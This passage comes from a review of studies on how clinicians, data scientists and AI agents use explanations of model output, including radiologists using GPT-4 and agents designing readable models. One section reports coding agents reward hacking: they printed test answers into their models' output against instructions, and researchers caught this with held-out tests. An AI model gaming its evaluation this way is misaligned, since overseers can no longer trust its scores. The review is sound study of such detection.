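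When a doctor's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, the doctor switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). A doctor who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both measures. CORA was right in most of these disagreements, so average accuracy rose even though the doctors gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong.

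The doctors also judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When they thought at least one did, they accepted right advice more often (77% of the time, against 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35%, against 92%). The citations may not have caused all of these differences. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, and a doctor who already finds an answer plausible may be quicker to see support for it in the sources.

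### Four groups of radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared explanation formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to each diagnose the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words.

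Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI. The other three saw output from an early-2024 version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, including its mistakes. Of these three, one saw a single diagnosis with little or no rationale, one saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and one saw step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

| Group | Radiologists | Gain in accuracy over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | Followed a wrong diagnosis with an incorrect explanation |
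|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 30 | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | No such cases | 30.4% |

For the ranked list, "followed" means that the radiologist gave the list's first diagnosis. Only the group with step-by-step reasoning clearly did better than the group without AI. It also beat the diagnosis-only group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the ranked-list group by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3).

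Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right, while a list of five options discouraged them from thinking of others. The rates in the table only partly support this account. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, so the reasoning does not seem to have helped them catch more errors. Those who saw the reasoning accepted right diagnoses somewhat more often, at 91% to 94% compared with 81% to 90%.

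Radiologists agreed with wrong advice far more often when it came as a ranked list. But in three of the seven cases where the list's first diagnosis was wrong, the second was right. A failure to think of unlisted diagnoses cannot explain mistakes in those three cases, because the right diagnosis was on the list.

### Format or a better diagnosis?

The quality of the advice differed among the three groups with AI. GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. When it listed diagnoses, it put the right one first in 13 cases. The instruction to reason step by step changed the content of the advice as well as its format.

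By a rough calculation, one more correct diagnosis in 20 cases could raise a group's accuracy by as much as 5 percentage points, if everyone would otherwise have missed that case and everyone accepts the advice. That could account for much of the 7.2-point lead over the diagnosis-only group. Under the same assumptions, three more correct diagnoses could add as much as 15 points, which exceeds the 9.7-point lead over the ranked-list group.

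However, the comparison with the list depends on what counts as a correct answer. The right diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 16 cases, as many as GPT-4 got right with step-by-step reasoning. By this count the two kinds of output were equally accurate, yet the radiologists made worse decisions with the list. That would suggest that the list format itself is a disadvantage, at least when the model often ranks the wrong diagnosis first.

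Spitzer and colleagues used two methods to account for the difference in GPT-4's accuracy. One was a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct in each case. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with a diagnosis alone, and 2.8 times as high as with a list. But the regression treats all wrong diagnoses alike, and the groups did not see the same ones, some of which may have been far more convincing than others.

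The other check kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right in all three formats, or both wrong in all three. On these cases the step-by-step group no longer had a clear advantage:

| Group | Accuracy on cases with equally right or wrong output |
|---|---|
| No AI | 77.6% |
| Diagnosis only | 89.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.0% |

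This result does not prove that format makes no difference either. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and the radiologists scored so high that GPT-4 was probably right in all or nearly all of them. If so, the comparison shows that radiologists accept correct advice in any of these formats, but not whether reasoning helps them reject wrong advice.

The formats also differed in length. The step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words and the diagnosis alone averaged 63. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the length of GPT-4's output, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took, the step-by-step group's lead over the group without AI fell from 12.2 to 4.6 points (1.0 to 8.1). Its lead over the diagnosis-only group fell to about 2.5 points. Length alone cannot explain the original result, because the ranked lists were even longer, at 209 words,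 and helped least.

The experiment therefore doesn't show whether format caused the gain. It does show that doctors made more correct diagnoses when GPT-4 reasoned step by step and they saw the result, which may be all a hospital needs to know when choosing a prompt. To isolate format, researchers would have to change only how they present the same diagnosis and supporting facts, as in the four versions of the loan explanation. They would also need plenty of wrong diagnoses, since the step-by-step group in this experiment saw only four.

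GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the radiologist groups. When a system is more accurate than its users, almost anything that makes them agree with it more will tend to raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge the advice.

### Weight of advice

A dose or an age is a number, so a doctor can follow advice partway. Researchers measure how far with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

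Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood for an operation, a system advises 6, and the surgeon settles on 5. The weight of advice is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75, because the surgeon moved three-quarters of the way toward the advice. A surgeon who ignored the advice would score 0, and one who adopted it fully would score 1. A negative value means the surgeon moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means the surgeon went past it.

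The formula does not include the right answer, so the weight of advice is 0.75 whatever the patient needed. If the patient needed 6 units, the surgeon's error shrank from 4 units to 1. If the patient needed 2, the surgeon started with the right answer and ended up 3 units off. An explanation that raises the weight of advice may therefore improve decisions or make them worse.

This limits what we can learn from *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025). Its participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They made decisions about patients described in short vignettes, before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation in words. Participants accepted it most when it came with the interpretation. Among senior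 faculty, the average weight of advice was 0.34 with no explanation, 0.57 with SHAP values and 0.73 with the interpretation added. In surgical departments, the corresponding averages were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Doctors who trusted the system more and were more satisfied with it also accepted more of its advice. The published summary recommends the findings as a guide to best practice, but they concern only acceptance and attitudes. To judge that recommendation, we would need to know how often the extra acceptance moved doctors towards the right order. Doctors given the clinical interpretation also received it in addition to the SHAP values, so they had more content as well as a different format.

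### Influence and rated usefulness

Explanations do not always increase acceptance of AI advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they set an hourly dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, they saw the patient's data alone or with the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, an AI system's suggested doses, or the suggested doses and an explanation.

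The suggested doses shifted the doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour relative to those of doctors who saw only the patient's data, and by 85 ml an hour when they came with an explanation. The average shift for the vasopressor was the same with and without an explanation. The doctors rated the explanations at around 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely.

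These explanations may have had so little effect partly because of their content. The AI system sorted patients into 750 groups and suggested a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This gave the doctor some idea of why the system chose that group, but not of why the dose would help. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements did not make physiological sense.

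Doctors disagree about the right doses for sepsis, so Nagendran and colleagues measured influence rather than accuracy. The explanations could have made doctors follow good suggestions more and bad ones less without changing their average influence. They searched for evidence of this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), which recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked during simulated cases.

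The doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed something was wrong. But they did not look noticeably more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, whichever of the four types they were given. The ratings were again a poor guide to attention, since doctors who called the explanations useful did not spend more time looking at them.

### Differences between sonographers

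An average can also hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The participants normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but here they judged by eye. Each estimated ages for 65 images without help, then with a model's estimates, and finally with the model's estimates and explanations. The explanations highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of the model's training images.

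The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when explanations were added. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant, but individual results varied widely. Two people's errors shrank by 7.1 days when they saw the explanations, and two others' grew by 4.4 and 4.6 days. One of the two who improved most said that seeing which areas the model had used increased their trust and understanding, while one of the two who did much worse said that the explanations made them lose interest in the model's estimates.

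Participants' age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations. Those who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones whose errors had shrunk (r = −0.74 between agreement that they helped and change in error). With only ten participants, this correlation could be quite different in another group. The intensive-care doctors' ratings, by contrast, did not match their behaviour.

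The participants may also have improved simply by deferring to the model, whose own average error was only 9.4 days. One of the two people who improved by 7.1 days went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%. The person whose error grew by 4.4 days went from 97% agreement to 69%. But the other person who improved by 7.1 days agreed with the model on only about a third of images throughout, so deference cannot be the whole explanation. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may have helped too.

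Nicolson and colleagues wanted to separate justified reliance from mere agreement. With estimates like these, it is not obvious how close the model has to be to count as "right". They compared it with the person instead. Write y for the true age, p₁ and p₂ for the person's first and final estimates, and m for the model's estimate. Then:

- The person relied on the model if |p₂ − m| < |p₁ − m|, meaning that they moved closer to it.
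- Reliance was justified if |m − y| < |p₁ − y|, meaning that the model was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate.

Over-reliance means moving an estimate closer to the model's when reliance is not justified, and under-reliance means not doing so when it is. By these definitions, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, but the difference was not significant.

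The definition is based on a person's behaviour, so it can count a good result as over-reliance. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, a sonographer first estimates 28, and the model estimates 33. The model is off by 3 weeks and the sonographer by 2. If the sonographer then moves to 30, the final answer is exactly right but counts as over-reliance. Averaging two estimates that err in opposite directions is often sensible, so researchers who use this measure should also report the final error.

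### Content and format tested apart

Most of these experiments changed content and format together. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) partly separated the two. It used explanations of QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from details such as age, smoking and symptoms. The content was either SHAP values or the results of a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which resets one input at a time to a healthy baseline value and records how much the predicted risk changes.

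Rago and colleagues showed the SHAP values as a chart and the Occlusion-1 values either as a chart or as text. Each participant saw the SHAP chart and one of the two Occlusion-1 versions. The participants were 94 members of the public, standing in for patients, and 69 medical students, standing in for doctors. They rated how well they understood each explanation on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Participants | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
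|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

The public found the same Occlusion-1 content clearer as text than as a chart, while the two charts with different content scored about the same, so format mattered more than content for them. The students did not prefer text to charts. Rago and colleagues did not include a text version of the SHAP values because they could not see how to write one that was both faithful and readable, so we cannot tell whether text would have helped there too.

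Results on a test of understanding were less encouraging. Participants chose which of four descriptions correctly stated what the percentages in the explanation meant, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Only the students did reliably better than guessing, and only with Occlusion-1, where about 40% of their answers were correct. Neither group did significantly better with one method than with the other.

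A reader could easily misinterpret the percentages in one of the paper's examples. QCancer gives a 65-year-old woman a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or oesophagus. The Occlusion-1 text attributes an increase of 30.8% to her difficulty swallowing, 28.7% to her age and 22.1% to indigestion, with smaller figures for three other inputs. Each figure measures the effect of resetting one input while leaving the rest alone, so the figures are not shares of a total. Together the six come to about 108%, over three times the predicted risk. One of the wrong descriptions in the test said that each percentage was a portion of that risk.

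Most participants could still pick out the most important factor. 86% of the students and 72% of the public got at least three of four such questions right. A chart or a sentence can therefore convey a ranking to people who misunderstand the numbers. If a doctor needs only the ranking, it would be safer to leave the numbers out.

### Preference and better decisions

Several other experiments asked practitioners which format they liked. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about explanations for a heart-failure warning. Most preferred a SHAP chart to a counterfactual or a short rule. They valued the counterfactual for pointing to an action, but a change that lowers the model's risk score would not necessarily help the patient. The interviews did not test whether the chart improved decisions.

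*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the preferences and decisions of 22 doctors who diagnosed lung disease with explanations laid out as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with key evidence highlighted. The doctors trusted the highlighted text most, and more of them chose it as their favourite than any other format. The decision tree took the least mental effort. The flowchart was slowest, at about 106 seconds a case, compared with 88 for the table.

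Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. But the doctors chose between only three diagnoses and were right at least 95% of the time in every format, which left little room for any format to improve accuracy. The experiment is more informative about time and effort. If two formats lead to the same decisions, a busy clinic has good reason to choose the quicker one.

People sometimes perform best with the explanations they prefer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. People who saw explanations written by a language model answered 72.5% of the questions correctly. Those who saw only the model's answer got 48.5%, and the model alone got 60%. Participants also rated these explanations most favourably.

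Unlike the radiologists working with GPT-4, these participants did better than the model advising them. This may be because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. A doctor who reads that a shadow on a scan "suggests infection" still has to judge the shadow, and the sentence adds little evidence. This could also explain why an incorrect explanation can be convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that a language model's explanations made doctors agree more with its diagnoses, even though a fair number of the explanations contained errors. It also cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice lowered doctors' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

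Reviews of the medical evidence disagree about how often explanations help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) includes 13 studies that tested how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations did more harm than good when the AI was wrong, because more clinicians accepted its advice when it came with an explanation.

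*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another 2026 review, is more positive. It reports gains in diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies and in trust or confidence in 24 of 33. Part of the disagreement may come from what the studies compared. In one of its examples, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI help that included explanations. That gain may come more from the AI's diagnosis than from its explanation. Jackson and colleagues also left out studies with fewer than 30 participants.

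The evidence gives some support to showing radiologists one main diagnosis, the findings for and against it, and a link from each finding to a place on the scan or a value in the patient's record. A single diagnosis avoids the ranked list's problem, and the links let the doctor check each finding. None of these experiments tested this exact combination. A hospital that tries it should have doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the system's in some cases, and then count separately how often they accept correct advice and how often they keep a correct diagnosis when the system is wrong. The dermatologists' results show that average accuracy can rise even while doctors abandon many of their correct answers.

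## Data analysts, human and machine, reading a fitted model

The doctors in these experiments decided about one patient at a time, but a data analyst usually wants to understand a whole model: which inputs matter, in which direction, and whether the model has learned something false from a fault in the data. The analyst fits the model to a table, such as a lender's past loans, and reads the software's report on the model. Until recently the analyst was a person looking at charts. Now the analyst is often an agent, a language model that runs code and works through a task in many steps, and it mostly reads text.

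Human and machine analysts both need an explanation that lets them predict what the model will do with new inputs and notice when its behaviour looks wrong. Researchers have mostly tested whether people can notice suspect behaviour and whether agents can predict what the model will do.

### People reading charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues examined how data scientists used two popular tools in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020): SHAP, applied to a model built from many decision trees, and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve for each input. Charts of these curves show the GAM itself, whereas SHAP charts only summarise the underlying model.

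Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work, then built those problems into a table of 1994 US census records and a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. For example, analysts often fill in missing values with the average. To imitate this, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the table's average. The model then predicted high incomes unusually often at age 38, and the charts showed a spike there.

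Eleven data scientists each received the data, the model, one of the tools and a tutorial, and answered questions that pointed towards each of the six problems. They got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but found only 2.5 of the problems on average. Four questioned the spike, while one participant accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one noticed that the table listed federal employees under three different names. The participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

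In a follow-up survey of 197 people, about half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did and were no more likely to voice suspicions. Overall, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards putting the model into use.

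Few participants understood the score axis that appeared on every chart. Only 5.6% could accurately describe it on charts of a single prediction, and 1.9% on the other two types of chart. About half did not understand it at all. Participants read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, but the two tools explained different models, so the charts may not be the only reason.

The 2020 study had no group without charts, so it could not show whether the charts helped or hurt. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They divided 119 practitioners into five groups and asked each participant five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same census data, such as which change to a person's details would flip the prediction.

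| Group | Correct answers | Minutes spent on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| GAM charts | 44.2% | 3.9 |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 |
| Interactive dashboard for a GAM | 40.9% | 3.3 |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 41.7% | 4.6 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. The groups with tools did little better. Many of their wrong answers seemed right from a quick look at the chart. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. The interactive tools, which they had hoped would make people think harder, only made the task more tiring than the plain charts did.

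The group without a tool still had some access to explanations. Its members could open hints, one of which contained a chart of a single prediction, and many read documentation and wrote their own code. They also worked at least four times as long as the others. The experiment therefore shows that people given ready-made charts tend to stop early, but not that the charts would mislead someone who studied them for 20 minutes.

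Experience changes how people use the charts. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore Titanic passenger data with SHAP. The novices studied every chart and built their account of the data around them. The experts started from their own hypotheses, skimmed the charts and checked their ideas with other methods. The novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

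The experts also preferred dense charts and tables of counterfactuals, which the novices found cluttered or confusing. The novices preferred bar charts, which some experts called too simple. All 23 participants were data scientists, so this difference fits the objection by Suresh and colleagues that a person's role is a poor guide to what they can read. Several experts also blamed SHAP for faults that were in the data or the model, so their caution did not always lead them to the right conclusion.

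### Agents that analyse data

Agents misjudge evidence too. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.2, a yes-or-no research question about each of 11 datasets. The datasets came from BLADE, a benchmark built on questions that expert analysts had already worked through. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

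For each dataset, Rewolinski and colleagues ran the agent 100 times with changes that should not affect the conclusion, such as renaming the columns. They ran it another 100 times after shuffling each column separately, which destroys any real relationship in the data. On five datasets, the agent clearly answered yes on the real data and answered differently on the shuffled data. On five others, its average answer was no. On the last, its average of 55.8 leaned towards yes, but its answers overlapped too much with its answers on the shuffled data.

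In the six cases without a well-supported yes, a single run could still produce a yes. The agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were. Agents also read too much into estimates that were not statistically significant.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* that part of the problem is that agents rely on statistical software whose output is designed for people. They therefore set out to create models that an agent can read, and to measure how well it reads them.

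### Testing what an agent can read

A model's programmer chooses the text that a Python program prints for the fitted model. A linear regression might print an equation, and a decision tree might print a diagram made of characters. An agent uses this text as its interface to the model. It can also run the model on inputs of its choice, but the text summarizes the whole model at once.

Singh and colleagues score a model by giving a language model only this text and asking questions about the fitted model's behaviour. The score is the share of questions it answers correctly. It is a test of simulatability with a machine as the reader. Their example uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that pulls the weights slightly towards zero:

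1. Generate data from a known rule, here y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus some noise. A third input, x₂, has no effect.
2. Fit the model and print it. The text includes the equation y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.
3. Give the text and one question to a language model, which was GPT-4o in most of the experiments.
4. Compare its reply with the correct answer, allowing a small numerical error.

To predict the output for x₀ = 2 with the other inputs at 0, the reader only has to put the numbers into the equation, which gives 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. To find the value of x₀ that would give a prediction of 6.5, the reader has to rearrange the equation, which gives (6.5 − 0.01) / 2.98 ≈ 2.18. GPT-4o passed three questions about the ridge model but failed an inverse question of this kind, even though the text contained every number it needed.

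That single failure is weak evidence, because the published example is inconsistent. It lists 8.50 as the prediction for x₀ = 2.18 with the other inputs at 0, but the printed equation gives about 6.5. The results across all the models are more convincing, since GPT-4o passed this inverse test for only 25% of them, compared with 90% for the simple prediction. Singh and colleagues point out that the inverse question would be easier with a decision tree, which shows its predictions at the ends of its branches. Which format is easier to read therefore depends partly on the question.

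They wrote 200 tests in six categories. The pass rates below cover existing and newly created models together:

| Category | Tests | Example | Pass rate for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Name the most important input | 97% |
| Point simulation | 43 | Predict the output when 12 inputs all matter | 24% |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | State the effect of raising an input by one unit | 79% |
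| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | Find the input that gives a target output | 25% |
| Structural understanding | 28 | Judge whether ten operations or fewer would compute the prediction | 81% |
| Complex function simulation | 37 | Predict the output of nested if-then rules | 59% |

Like the patients and students who saw explanations of cancer risk, GPT-4o could usually pick out the most important factor but had more trouble with the numbers.

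These tests largely avoid one of the shortcuts that Poché and colleagues found, in which a language model ignores the explanation and solves the original task itself. The data are artificial and the inputs have names like x₀, so general knowledge helps little. The language model can still guess, however. TabPFN, a neural network whose printed text reveals little about its predictions, scored 17% with GPT-4o as the reader but close to zero with the newer GPT-5.4, which more often declined to answer when the text lacked the information.

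### A coding agent redesigns the model

Singh and colleagues then had coding agents design models to do well on this score. An agent, either Claude Code or Codex, received one file containing the code for a simple model. The code specified how the model learned from data, how it made predictions and what it printed. The agent went through the same cycle again and again:

1. Change the code to try a new idea.
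2. Measure the model's prediction errors on 65 datasets, and its score on 43 of the 200 tests.
3. Record the idea and both results in a file, then start again.

The agent's instructions were to build something new instead of adjusting a known model, and to keep going until someone stopped it. Most runs lasted 50 to 200 cycles. Nine runs produced 467 working models, which Singh and colleagues compared with 16 existing ones. They measured how readable the models were using the other 157 tests, which the agents had not seen.

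To compare accuracy, the researchers ranked all the models by error on each dataset, averaged the ranks and scaled them so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. Among the existing models, the more accurate ones tended to be less readable. TabPFN ranked 0.16 but scored only 17% on readability. The most readable models, including ordinary linear regression at 69%, ranked between 0.60 and 0.82.

Several evolved models did well on both accuracy and readability. HingeEBM ranked 0.19 and scored 71%, and TeacherStudentRuleSpline ranked 0.36 and scored 80%. HingeEBM scored only slightly better than linear regression on readability, so its main advantage is accuracy.

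### Better analyses on BLADE

A readable model is useful to an agent only if it leads to better analyses. Singh and colleagues put ten evolved models into a software package with instructions and gave it to four agents working on 13 BLADE datasets. GPT-4o compared each agent's analysis with one by human experts and scored it from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

| Agent | Standard tools | With the evolved models | Gain |
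|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

The strongest agent gained least, partly because its marks were already high. More capable agents may gain even less on this benchmark.

An agent might also do better simply because its instructions point it to a particular package. To check this, Singh and colleagues used the same wording to point agents to either of two existing packages, imodels or interpretML. The average marks of the two Copilot agents changed by between −2.4% and +3.4%, which was within the margin of error. Codex gained just under 3% with either package. Pointing an agent to a package therefore explains little of the improvement.

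It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the format. The evolved models differ from the existing ones in how they predict as well as what they print, and they came with their own instructions. The agents with standard tools also had text to read, because those tools print tables of coefficients. Researchers could isolate the effect of the format by giving agents the same fitted model with two different printed texts.

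The text did seem to matter with HingeEBM, which prints one coefficient for each input it uses. An agent can read the direction and size of the effect from that coefficient. On a dataset about mortgage lending in Boston, the coefficients drew attention to a small effect of the applicant's gender, and the Gemini agent's average mark rose from 4.6 to 8.6.

The other example is more doubtful. On a dataset about contests between groups of capuchin monkeys, the coefficients let agents report the direction of an effect and not only whether it was statistically significant, which raised the completeness marks of Claude Code and Codex by 2.7 points. But the capuchin dataset is one of the five on which Rewolinski and colleagues found no evidence for a yes answer, and the agent's answers on it overlapped heavily with its answers on noise. A printed coefficient always has a sign, even when the data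 are too weak to support one, so an agent that reports the sign may give a more complete analysis that is also more likely to be wrong.

### Short texts and simplified displays

One of the two patterns Singh and colleagues found in the ten models is a hard limit on the length of the printed text. For example, one model is a decision tree with only four end points, and others keep a fixed number of inputs or print a single equation. Many existing models print more as the data become more complex, and several of them were hard for GPT-4o to use. Long explanations cause trouble for people too. They overloaded readers in an experiment by Lage and colleagues, which Kaur and colleagues cite in their 2020 study.

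A strict limit can simplify the whole model, so the text can still describe it exactly. The tree with four leaves is an example, but it ranked only 0.59 for accuracy.

The other pattern, found in eight of the ten models, is to print something optimised separately from the predictor and often simpler. The printed text can then omit part of how the model predicts, as it does with HingeEBM. HingeEBM first fits a set of straight-line segments to the data. If enough variation remains unexplained, it fits a second, more flexible model to the errors and adds the two predictions together. The printed text leaves out the second model and reduces the segments for each input to a single slope.

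Singh and colleagues demonstrate it on data in which the effect of x₂ bends at zero. Raising x₂ by one unit adds 1.5 to the output when x₂ is positive but only 0.3 when it is negative. HingeEBM prints:

y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

The equation's slope for x₂ is about right above zero but five times too steep below it. At x₂ = −2, with the other inputs at 0, the equation gives about −3.2, while the true value is −0.6. This error of about 2.6 is larger than the effect of a one-unit change in x₀, the strongest input. The full model captures this change in slope, so an agent that relies on the text would be wrong about the model as well as the data.

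The text is also headed "Ridge Regression", although the model is not a ridge regression. An agent cannot learn from the text that a hidden part changes the predictions. A lender that wrote its refusal letters from such a text could give applicants reasons that its model did not use.

HingeEBM's two scores come from different kinds of data. Its accuracy rank of 0.19 comes from 65 datasets, most of them real, where the hidden part can improve the predictions. Its readability score of 71% comes from small artificial problems, and in many of these the true rule is a straight line, which leaves the hidden part little to correct. The readability score therefore does not mean that a reader could predict 71% of HingeEBM's behaviour on a real table. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same questions about models fitted to the real tables.

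A simplified display can be reasonable. An analyst who wants to know whether income raises or lowers a score may need only an approximate slope, and SHAP charts simplify complex models too. But the reader should know that the display is an approximation and how rough it is. HingeEBM could print one more line with the average difference between the equation's predictions and the full model's, and the range of inputs where they differ most.

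Another evolved model, SmartAdditive, loses less information. It prints a slope only when a straight line fits an input's effect closely (R² above 0.90), and otherwise prints a table of values. In the same demonstration, it gave slopes for x₀ and x₁ and a table for x₂ that showed the bend. Its held-out score was 73%, slightly higher than HingeEBM's, but its accuracy rank was much worse, at 0.62.

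### Printed answers and machine judges

Some coding agents raised the scores of their evolved models by cheating. The agents could read the 43 tests, and some wrote models whose printed text contained the answers, although their instructions forbade this. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. It was most common when Codex ran at its highest reasoning setting.

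Singh and colleagues detected these models with 157 held-out tests, where printing the answers to the original tests does not help. Some models scored well on the original tests but much worse on the new ones, so the researchers read their texts to find out why. Among the remaining models, the two scores were fairly closely related (r = 0.65), though excluding the worst mismatches makes the correlation look stronger. The researchers suggest hiding the tests behind an interface so that the agent receives only a score.

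Held-out tests are less effective at detecting an oversimplified display. If the new problems are as simple as the old ones, a display that omits part of the model can do equally well on both.

The results also depend on which language model reads the text. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-4o, they ranked the fitted models in a similar order (correlations of 0.83 and 0.85), but GPT-5.4 was stricter, and HingeEBM's score fell to 50%. When GPT-5.4 was the reader during the design process, the coding agent favoured simple linear models and small trees over the bent lines of HingeEBM. A format that suits one language model may therefore not be best for another, including its successor.

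GPT-4o also graded the BLADE analyses. It graded each one three times, which evens out random variation but not a consistent bias, such as a preference for analyses that quote many coefficients. Singh and colleagues note that having an expert analysis to compare against makes grading easier, but they did not have people grade the same analyses as a check.

### Can people read the evolved formats?

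Nobody has tested this, and Singh and colleagues leave it to future user studies. A short equation or a tree with four end points looks easy enough for a person to use, and someone with a calculator could probably answer many of the 200 questions. The experts in Naqvi and colleagues' study might be less satisfied, since they wanted to know how SHAP had calculated its values and distrusted simple charts.

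Faults in the data could be harder to notice with these formats than with charts. Suppose HingeEBM had been trained on the census table in which 10% of high earners were listed as age 38. It prints one slope for age, so neither a person nor an agent could find the spike in the text, even if the hidden part of the model had learned it. With charts, four of the 11 data scientists noticed the spike. None of the 200 tests measures whether a reader can spot a fault like this.

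Researchers could test people and agents on the same model, fitted to the census table with its planted faults and presented both as charts and as printed text. They could then count how many faults each kind of reader finds and how many predictions it gets right in each format.

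## A network that must predict or rebuild activations from a description

An analyst can read the printout of a small fitted model in a minute, but a large language model has far too many parts for that. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. A neuron supplies one number in such a list. OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. At a minute per description, one person would need 640 eight-hour days to read them all, without checking any against the neuron's behaviour.

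Researchers therefore use machines to grade the descriptions as well as write them. Unlike most users of descriptions, the grader uses them only to predict or rebuild activations.

### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method behind most later work:

1. Run the model on many texts and record the neuron's activation at each token.
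2. Show a language model some of the texts that activated the neuron most, with the activations, and ask for a short description.
3. Give a second language model, the simulator, only the description and some further texts. It predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
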